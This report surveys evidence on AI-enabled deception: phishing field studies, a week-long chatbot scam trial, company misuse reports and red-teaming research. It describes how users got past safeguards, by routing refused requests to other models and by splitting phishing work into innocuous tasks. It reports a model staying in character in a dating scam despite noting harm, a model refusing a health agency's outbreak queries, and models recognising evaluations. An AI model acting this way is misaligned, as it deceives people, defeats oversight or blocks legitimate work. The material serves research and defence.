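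Emails based on more information about the target did not get more clicks. The click rate was 12.7% among people with short profiles, 12.1% among those with medium ones and 6.3% among those with the longest. The emails based on long profiles used slightly less of the detail in the profiles. People with a large online presence may also be more wary. They clicked less often on the generic emails too, but that difference could easily have been chance.

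Staff had received a warning and training material a week before the first email, which should have lowered the rates. But the university also let the emails past its spam filter, which should have raised them, since a real attacker would have had to evade the filter.

An earlier field study, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), tested emails written by models and by people on about 9,000 employees of another large public university. None of the emails was personalised, and the model-written ones did about as well as the human-written ones. Together, the two field studies suggest that an attacker gains little from a model's fluent writing alone, and that most of the gain comes from low-effort research on the target.

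### What people say they would do

Some researchers avoid deceiving anyone by showing people phishing emails and asking for their opinion. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails that GPT-4o had written for them, knowing that every email was simulated phishing. They said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when an email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it also included their name, job title, duties, a colleague and a shared project.

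In Braunschweig, about one in ten people clicked on a personalised email, far fewer than said they would in the survey, so stated intentions are a poor estimate of real click rates. The survey is more useful for its comparisons and for the reasons people gave. About a third of the comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or too vague to fit the person's job. Such mistakes may explain part of the gap between the model and the expert in Braunschweig. As emails became more personal, people who said they would not click also became less likely to report them and more likely to just delete them, which would leave an employer's security team knowing less about an attack.

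Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five older models write nearly 18,000 phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They didn't send the emails, but had 70 other people rate samples for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the raters found the models' emails (2.75) slightly less suspicious than genuine emails (about 3) and much less suspicious than real phishing emails (4.44).

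That result is less alarming than it sounds. The real phishing emails were ones that people had reported, so they probably included few of the most convincing, which people are less likely to notice. The legitimate emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have looked odd to modern readers. The raters also didn't know the targets, so they couldn't tell whether personal details were true.

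### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues also ran the only one of these experiments to test a long deception. They told 22 people that they would get to know two strangers over WhatsApp, talking to each for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One stranger was a trained member of the university's staff. The other was a program, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that delayed its replies and wrote casually to pass for a person. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

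On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded ten participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Participants also gave the model higher scores for trust, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two were equally trusted. They sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one participant called its company "almost addictive".

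The difference in compliance is less certain than the percentages suggest. Every participant dealt with both partners, so the evidence for a difference comes only from people who obeyed one and not the other. Ten people installed the model's app and four installed the human's. By an exact test, that difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four also installed the model's app. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred one to the other. Ten of the 32 people who began the experiment dropped out, though the researchers say this had nothing to do with the study.

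The human partners had six hours of training and did the task as part of their jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice and desperate motives. The model may therefore have outperformed conscientious beginners rather than professionals. But its attentiveness was still an advantage, and a criminal could reproduce it at any hour and with many victims at once.

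Several participants briefly suspected the model but accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may also have noticed something strange but had no reason to act on it, as many victims of real scams report.

The experiment supports the claim that a model can win people's trust over a week of texting, but it can't show how many of them would have lost money. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, and real scammers take weeks or months to persuade people to do that.

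### Voice calls

There is much less evidence about telephone fraud, which security researchers call vishing. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a trial in which an AI system phoned people who were playing employees of an invented company. The researchers gave participants both public and sensitive information about the company and told them to help callers. Each participant took three calls of up to ten minutes, without knowing whether the caller meant harm. Four successive groups received increasingly explicit warnings about giving information to strangers.

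This design can show whether a warning makes people more careful and whether they notice that the caller is a machine. It provides weaker evidence about real fraud, because the secrets were invented and nobody stood to lose anything by giving them away.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to the openings of scam calls and judged whether the voices were human or artificial, knowing that the clips included both. Someone answering a real call is not listening for that, so even a good score would offer limited reassurance. The clips also stopped before the caller asked for anything. Neither experiment tested the fraud that probably worries people most, in which a caller imitates a relative's voice.

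### From a click to a loss

Researchers differed in how much they told participants. The participants in the 2024 study expected marketing, the older volunteers expected a study about emails, and the staff in Braunschweig expected a phishing test at some point. Gressel and colleagues' participants thought they were talking to two people. An ethics board approved that deception on condition that the researchers watch the chats for signs of distress and tell everyone the truth at the end.

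These conditions can change how many people fall for a message, so none of the rates applies directly to the general public. A click rate of 54% in one trial and 10% in another doesn't mean the first model was five times as persuasive. Comparisons within one trial are more reliable, as long as the groups are alike.

The 2024 trial, the test on older volunteers and the one in Braunschweig all stopped at the click. People who clicked saw a survey or an explanation, not a request for a password or a payment. Somebody who clicks may realise the mistake on the next page, or a bank may stop the transfer, as it did for the retired physician. Heiding and colleagues tried to bridge the gap with an economic estimate:

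profit per hour = emails per hour × (click rate × share of clicks that pay × payment − cost per email) − hourly wage

For the automated emails, the researchers assumed that a scammer sends 60 emails an hour at five cents each, receives $136 per successful fraud and gives up the average American wage of $34.55 an hour from an honest job. They had no good figure for the share of clicks that lead to a payment, so they used 2.35%, a figure from online shopping. With a click rate of 53.8%, the profit is 60 × (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.05) − $34.55, or about $66 an hour.

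The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig and everything else unchanged, the scammer would earn about $18 an hour less than in an honest job. At the Russian wage of $5.47, which Heiding and colleagues also considered, the same scammer would earn about $11 an hour more than in an honest job. Their best-known estimate, that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, is similarly fragile, because in five of their six scenarios the human expert earned less than an honest wage and so made no profit to compare with.

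The formula may also overstate the cost of automated emails, because it counts a minute of the scammer's time for each one. A program that needs no supervision could send far more than 60 an hour. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. When research and writing cost a few cents, an attacker can afford to tailor emails to people who would not have been worth half an hour of work.

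### Models that look for phishing

The same models can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. Oddly, it caught every phishing email written by an expert or a model, and all ten it missed were among the 53 ordinary ones from online databases. It often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, a clue that would be missing if a criminal had taken over a real colleague's account.

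Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of honest mail would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18. In an inbox with 990 honest emails and 10 phishing ones, it would raise about 150 false alarms, and its owner would soon ignore them. The 2026 version of the paper acknowledges that the test set was unbalanced and recommends balanced ones for future tests.

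In a smaller test, five models detected more phishing when researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what it was for. But asking about suspicion also led the model from the French company Mistral to flag many legitimate emails. The risk is greater when a model handles email by itself. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that email agents could fail more than 97% of the time when researchers optimised their instructions to weaken the agents.

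Heiding and Lermen point out that a criminal with access to the model used as a detector can rewrite an email until the model no longer flags it, and that hidden text in an email can mislead the model. They have more confidence in digital proof of who sent a message, because better writing doesn't help an attacker forge it.

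## Misuse recorded by AI companies

AI companies can observe real misuse, which experiments can only imitate. People who use a chatbot for fraud or weapons research usually leave a record of what they asked it. Outsiders can't read these records, so the public learns about misuse from the cases that companies publish and from what employees tell journalists.

### How companies find misuse

Detection often begins with an automated system that flags a conversation. According to BGR, when OpenAI's system flags a biology request as risky, ChatGPT should not answer it, and a person then reviews the chat. OpenAI may suspend the account and, in "egregious cases", may involve the police. Investigators at Anthropic also look for other accounts run by the same people. These accounts may share servers or a reseller.

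AI companies discover some cases of misuse through outside tips. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking user who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The project also independently confirmed who was involved, which is more outside checking than most published cases get.

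An AI company can see someone plan an operation and write the material for it, but it usually can't track the text once it leaves the platform. It may not see the planning or writing either if the customer uses the model through a service with zero data retention, which keeps no copy of the conversations.

The September report consists mainly of case studies in seven areas, from hacking to biology. For hacking and fraud, it often lists web addresses and other traces that security teams can look for. For biology, it leaves out the countries and institutions because naming them could endanger the scientists. That is a fair reason, but without those details nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the research was as worrying as the company thought.

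### Five biology cases

The users in all five biology cases were working scientists, and they or their suppliers had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude in certain countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in this case a virus's ability to spread and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Its developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused.

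Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and governments, but the operator returned within days. The developers then had Claude write much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. They described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals, a common goal for programmers. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the write-ups.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help, and that a stronger model would have given substantially more. The researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus.

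The third user did get a strong model, Claude Opus 5, which drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application was about how a family of viruses disables the immune system, and the filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. This user was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers using a single reseller's account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

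The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals and a program to design improved versions, saying the goal was to find painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned a range of toxins on a computer for a national research programme. Claude helped write that programme's quarterly reports and was told to keep the descriptions of some substances vague. The filter stopped very little of this work, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop specialists from designing new molecules.

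### Acting without knowing the purpose

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Research into how a virus could become more dangerous may help others recognise a dangerous strain early or make a vaccine, but it could also help someone produce that strain. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

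Anthropic couldn't settle the question from the text of a request, so it looked at the circumstances, such as the military institute, the hidden locations and the vague reports. Anyone who wants to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to hide their location, whatever they study, so hiding it reveals almost nothing about their purpose. A request to disguise which toxins a report is about is more suspicious, though scientists also keep unpublished work from rivals.

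The company could act without knowing the purpose because its rules forbid use from those countries, which is the reason it gives for the bans in both toxin cases. It also had a precautionary argument, that helping a real weapons programme could kill a great many people and would be much worse than mistakenly depriving a scientist of a tool. Tests had shown that its 2025 models were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but it can no longer say that of its newest models.

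Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is to verify users' identities and workplaces and keep enough data to notice misuse. The toxin cases support this, because no filter based only on the text could have distinguished a drug project from a weapons project. The first case shows how hard this would be to do well, since the operator returned under new identities and had a competitor's model ready for anything Claude declined.

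### The people who asked ChatGPT about poisons

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons and biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Current and former employees of the leading AI companies told the newspaper that the instructions were patient and simple enough for a high school student.

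Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the ChatGPT exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. Few of the biological weapons transcripts from testers got this kind of review. But the experts' judgment of the ChatGPT answers is second-hand and covers only some of them. It also doesn't show how many people ChatGPT refused, or whether anyone who got an answer could have acted on it.

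The users' intentions are mostly unknown. According to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), one user got detailed instructions for a highly toxic substance and then said they wanted to kill their parents. But a novelist, a curious student or somebody testing the safeguards might ask similar questions to a poisoner's. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes the same uncertainty about similar questions put to other companies' chatbots.

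OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and no American law required it to. It told the Journal that it passes such conversations to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The bans support its claim that it can identify such attempts, but some of the users had already received instructions by the time they were banned.

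In May 2026, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats. A second bill in Congress, from June, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents.

By 2024, OpenAI had found in internal tests that ChatGPT was vulnerable to extended questioning. In 2025, according to The Next Web, employees predicted that the models could eventually give meaningful help to people with limited training in biology. OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT that summer, and the surge of questions followed. In 2026, Cisco found the same weakness in a test reported in the same Journal article.

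The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, while executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because that would block health researchers. It also reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. The Next Web gives the rating as "High" and mentions no change, so it is uncertain whether the rating was lowered.

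The executives' worry was reasonable. Earlier in 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship because the model refused questions containing the word "pathogen".

### Fraud with victims

The fraud cases are much firmer evidence of harm. In the largest case, the victims were talking to the model, so Anthropic could count them.

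A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users, mostly or entirely in the United States. It handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per user. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more.

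The studio also hired real people and mixed them in with the invented ones, about one for every three. The real people made live video calls and followed users on social media, which reassured anyone who had begun to doubt. The studio paid them for each message and call, and a different company's model suggested replies for them to send. The studio's software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users suspected they were talking to a machine.

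Claude's safeguards did almost nothing to stop this. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the user was paying under a false impression. Gressel and colleagues had found that filters had the same difficulty with romance scams. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning, and some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The model stayed in character anyway, which is harder to excuse because it had the relevant facts.

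None of the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed described an operation that a model ran from start to finish. The dating network came fairly close, but it sold messages, which probably cost each victim far less than a fake investment would. Anthropic reported the number of people and messages, not the money lost.

OpenAI has found similar schemes. In its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it announced bans on romance scammers and on people who posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials; Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises the report. OpenAI adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve more than one AI model. The dating network used at least three models, so each provider saw only part of the fraud until Anthropic shared its findings.

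### Phishing outside the laboratory

The phishing trials on volunteers mostly tested only whether people clicked a link. AI companies' records can cover the later stages of an attack, because attackers now use models for those stages too.

Anthropic describes a spying operation whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state hackers. Its operators used Claude to research and register web addresses, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for people who fell for them. The operators stepped in mainly to adjust the automated procedures. They targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and armed forces, and took email records from at least eight.

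These were real thefts, but we can't tell from this case how much the model contributed. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it has no comparison group of equally skilled spies working without AI. There is also no click rate to compare with those from the trials.

In another phishing case, from Iran, Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into small, ordinary-looking web development tasks over several sessions, since the code for a fake password page is much the same as the code for a bank's real one.

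A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of what Anthropic found drew little visible response from real readers. Anthropic says the same of most of the propaganda in its report. The exceptions were operations that could broadcast through state media, which already had an audience.

### What 832 banned accounts add

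Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, to classify what each account did. Unlike individual cases, this larger set can show which kinds of misuse are common and whether they are changing.

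About two thirds of the accounts (560) had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move around inside a network after breaking in, which is more difficult. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%, while the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%.

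If the two periods contained similar numbers of accounts, a rise from 33% to 56% is far too large to be chance. Attackers may have become more ambitious, Anthropic may have got better at noticing complicated attacks, or both. The fall in phishing's share doesn't mean that phishing became less common. If a company bans 300 accounts in one period, 90 of them for phishing, and 600 in the next, 150 of them for phishing, the share falls from 30% to 25% even though the number rises by two thirds.

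The study also found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. That small difference fits Anthropic's view that AI now performs technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. Showing how much has changed would require a similar count from before chatbots.

The study includes only the 832 accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to assess the techniques, so it probably over-represents heavy users compared with people who asked for a single phishing email. It also covers only cyber misuse, so its percentages can't be applied to biology or dating fraud, where the users, filters and detection methods are all different.

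### What companies miss and what they choose to publish

The records confirm what the experiments suggested about deception, and they include real victims. They also show that people ask for dangerous help with biology, that some get accurate answers, and that trained scientists use models in research that could contribute to a weapon. They include no attack that a model's biological advice made possible. Anthropic interprets its five cases as evidence that state-linked scientists evade its controls, not as a sign that a biological threat is imminent.

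That absence is only weakly reassuring. Frauds are common and produce victims within days, whereas a biological attack would be rare and slow to prepare. If such attacks happened on average once every ten years, a nine-month record would contain none about 93% of the time (e^(−0.75/10)).

A model can also contribute to violence without making attackers much more capable. Pearl mentions a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. He points out that a decent book on motorcycling would probably have helped them as much.

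Published cases understate misuse because companies can report only what they detect. They miss people who conceal their purpose well, and they can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own hardware. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but didn't affect the system itself. In a study of China-linked accounts, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* calls its cases "a limited snapshot" of how people use different models for such work.

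Company reports can also make misuse look worse than it usually is. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five case studies alone would give a very different impression. Companies also have an interest in publishing dramatic cases, because they can use them to advertise their vigilance. Anthropic's cases also support its arguments for identity checks, data retention and limits on access from certain countries.

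These cases partly reflect where investigators looked. That 30-day search covered only institutions linked to hostile states, and all five biology cases involved evading regional limits. A scientist doing the same research in a permitted country, under their own name, would have broken no regional rule and might never have been noticed.

The number of published cases is a poor way to compare companies. A company that publishes none may have few dangerous users, may not be looking for them, or may prefer not to disclose what it finds. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, as far as it knew, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. By then, OpenAI had banned hundreds of people for asking about poisons and biological weapons, and the public learned of the bans from a newspaper.

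## What red teaming prevents, and what follows when it is skipped

The case for red teaming before release depends on four claims: that models have faults when developers release them, that testers can find some of them, that developers can fix some of what testers find, and that fixing a fault before release avoids harm. The evidence is strong for the first two claims and mixed for the third. It is thin for the fourth because nobody can observe an attack that a repair prevented.

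Even if all four are true, the gain from red teaming can be modest. Suppose a model has ten separate faults, and each lets through 1% of an attacker's attempts. One attempt in ten then succeeds. If testers find six faults and developers fix four of them, six of the original ten remain, and the attacker needs about 17 attempts on average instead of 10. The real gain is probably larger, because testers tend to find the easiest faults first, which attackers would also have found soonest.

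### Finding faults

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a mixture of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six exposed harmful behaviour. Developers had already evaluated every model with other, more systematic methods, which seemed to have missed problems that red teaming revealed.

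Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teamers can start from the damage a product might do and work backwards. In one operation, a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused harmful requests in the text but often complied when the instructions were in a picture. A text-only benchmark would have missed this fault. In another operation, the team jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software to make an automated telephone scammer.

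### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside testers that month and released the model in March 2023. More than 50 experts in fields from chemistry to election disinformation tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares how an early version with few safeguards and the launch version answered the same prompts.

The early version produced harmful content in response to seven of these prompts, including help with money laundering and with buying unlicensed guns. The launch version refused six of them, but it still wrote a hostile sentence about Jews when asked to reword an antisemitic statement so that Twitter would not remove it. OpenAI says it cherry-picked its examples, so these results don't show how often the repairs work in general.

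The report also says that OpenAI added the testers' prompts to a training set that came mostly from customers' conversations. A version of GPT-4 then graded the new model's answers against written rules, and OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. To make the difference between the two kinds of request clearer, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests as very similar but harmless ones.

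In the best-known result, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That figure reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two models. Even a full comparison of the early and launch versions of GPT-4 would not separate the effect of red teaming from that of the other safety training. OpenAI described the safeguards as still brittle in some cases and said that training on attempts to get around them had not solved jailbreaks.

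Later repairs are harder to examine. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI writes that its work in 2025 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is FAR.AI's account of its own work, and it gives no before-and-after figures. Meta published a figure for Llama 2, but it measures whether each version resists attacks that worked on the previous one. A new attack may still exploit the same weakness.

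Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether companies had dealt with the problems their testers found, because the companies gave few details and followed no common standard for reporting improvements. None of the six exercises they reviewed led a company to cancel a release. Repairs may have been enough in some cases, but the researchers also point out that internal teams have conflicting interests and outside teams rarely have the power to stop a launch. Testing can delay a launch, as it did for one size of Llama 2. FAR.AI mentions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a leading company recently postponed a model until stronger biological and cyber safeguards were ready.

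### Does a repair avoid harm?

A lower attack success rate means a model gave fewer harmful answers in a test. It may not mean fewer victims, since attackers can switch to another model. Fixing a fault before release prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have exploited it before the developer found it some other way.

Finding a fault before release matters more for some faults than for others. A company that hosts its model can fix a jailbreak after release, so late discovery matters only for the harm done in the meantime. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A leak of training data does its damage at once, and ChatGPT had been public for about eight months when researchers discovered in 2023 how to make it print memorized text.

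The strongest argument for testing a model before release is that some mistakes can't be undone, so a few weeks of testing are worthwhile even if the chance of serious misuse is small. The argument holds without proof that a particular exercise prevented harm to someone, as long as the testers look for the right faults and the company acts on what they find.

### Not testing, not publishing and not acting

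A company can skip testing, test but keep the results to itself, or test and leave the faults unfixed. Outsiders often see only that someone has jailbroken the model, and assume that nobody tested it.

In the best-documented failures, companies did not act on weaknesses that had already been found. OpenAI's own tests exposed ChatGPT's weakness to persistent questioning two years before Cisco's tests did. Mindgard says Moonshot did not answer a report of a jailbreak until the BBC asked about it. More testing would have done little good in either case unless someone acted on the results.

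Failing to publish the results of red teaming is a separate fault from skipping it, and is sometimes justified. Companies shared examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. A company can reasonably withhold a working jailbreak or a dangerous answer, but it has less reason to withhold which risks it tested, how long the testers had or what the exercise cost. No company published the full cost of its exercise.

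Outsiders who find a fault can also have trouble reporting it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent reporting channels, secrecy agreements that prevent publication, and companies with an incentive to play down the reports they receive. Merely looking for harmful outputs can break a company's terms of use, and companies' legal protection for people who report ordinary software flaws often excludes jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers, so he knows the problem first-hand and has an interest in how companies solve it.

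It is hardest to establish that a company did no testing, and few companies would openly defend doing none. In a survey cited in the 2024 review, 98% of respondents from leading AI labs agreed that labs should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. A company is therefore more likely to test too little or too late than to reject testing on principle.

### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. It rivalled OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests and had reportedly cost far less to train. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania then ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests about subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. The program got R1 to comply with all 50, at a total cost of less than $50. Given that result, its success rate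 on all 400 requests would very probably have been above 90%.

R1 was the only model to fail every time, according to SecurityWeek, which lists models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the others in the test. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives failure rates of 26% for o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two differ by only five requests out of 50, which could easily be chance, but both are too far below R1 for chance to explain the difference.

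Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised its safeguards. The test shows that R1's safeguards were very weak, but doesn't show why. DeepSeek may have skipped red teaming, or tested the model and released it anyway. Cisco sells security products for AI, and used the result to recommend that businesses add third-party protection.

Commenters on Cisco's post noticed that some American models had not done much better, and one put OpenAI's older GPT-4o at 86%. If red teaming explained the ranking, GPT-4o should have done about as well as o1, since OpenAI made both and had used red teams since at least GPT-4.

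All the models in that test are now out of date, and the best-defended ones have improved a great deal, as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro still failed nearly every time in *Security Stress Test*, but Cisco and FAR.AI used different attacks and requests, so the two results can't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards got better or worse. An old jailbreak, already public on the internet, still worked on V4-Pro, which is more telling. DeepSeek could have found that fault by trying the jailbreak, even without red teamers of its own.

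### Why comparing companies doesn't measure red teaming

A company that spends more on red teaming usually also spends more on filters, safety training and staff who monitor accounts. If its models resist attacks better, any of these could be the reason. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the UK AI Security Institute as crediting the effort that companies put into "building, testing, and deploying strong defences", which does not separate testing from the defences it is supposed to improve.

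One company's model may also allow more than another's by design, or because the company leaves filtering to the businesses that buy it. A company that red teams its model could even look worse than a competitor that doesn't, if it publishes the failures it finds.

An experiment within one company would be more informative. After testers had found a few hundred faults, the developer could train the model against a randomly chosen half of them, then try all the attacks again. If attacks using the other half also worked less often, the training would have helped with faults it did not target. If only the attacks the model was trained against worked less often, the repairs would be narrow, and an attacker could expect to find more faults. The developer could run this experiment on a private copy and fix the remaining known faults before release.

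### What testers are told to look for

A red team can overlook a fault because its instructions don't cover it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others did not define it.

To measure the effect, they took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. That made 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set. They tried every prompt on five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all, and about 20,800 produced usable answers.

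Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time overall when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% against 18.7%. Very specific instructions could also make a model look safer. On the largest target model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named a particular poison. The model probably refused requests about that poison more reliably than requests about other things the attacker could choose under the general instructions.

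A typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model altered them by a factor of 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these changes would raise it to about 20% and 21% respectively. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model, but neither had a very large effect. Together, the instructions, kinds of harm and models explained only about a tenth of the variation.

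The findings about examples and definitions are the least certain. Those features came with the five original texts, so any other difference between the texts could explain the results. The attackers were also machines, and people might respond to instructions differently. The researchers found the same general patterns when they repeated the work using a stronger commercial model. Publishing the instructions alongside the results, as they advise, still seems right, because a report of few faults in an area means little if the testers had no reason to look there.

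The people who design the tests decide what counts as a fault. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts. They found that practitioners tended to overlook who would use a model and in what setting, and that some risks appeared only over several messages or in other languages. Time limits narrow the search further. In some early exercises, testers with less than an hour kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get.

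### Later attacks and models that notice tests

Testing before release can only cover attacks that someone has already thought of. Even FAR.AI's large collection of attacks leaves out those that adapt to a model's responses. Updates can also undo earlier fixes. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends repeated red teaming to check whether a change has introduced a new flaw or weakened a working safeguard.

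Newer models often recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Those evaluations examine how a model behaves of its own accord, so their results can be badly misleading if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

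The effect on jailbreak tests is harder to predict. A criminal and a tester may send exactly the same words, which leaves the model little basis for telling them apart. But if a model treats an artificial-looking request as a test, it might refuse more often than it would with a real attacker, or comply because a test seems harmless. Testers can reduce the problem by using requests that resemble real misuse, which companies can draw from their own records.

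### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues brought the phrase "security theater", meaning a measure that reassures people without protecting them, into the debate about red teaming. They objected to using red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI, but accepted that it finds real faults and that companies may use it effectively in private. The 2023 American executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, mentioned red teaming eight times but did not settle who should do it, what they should look for or what should happen to their findings.

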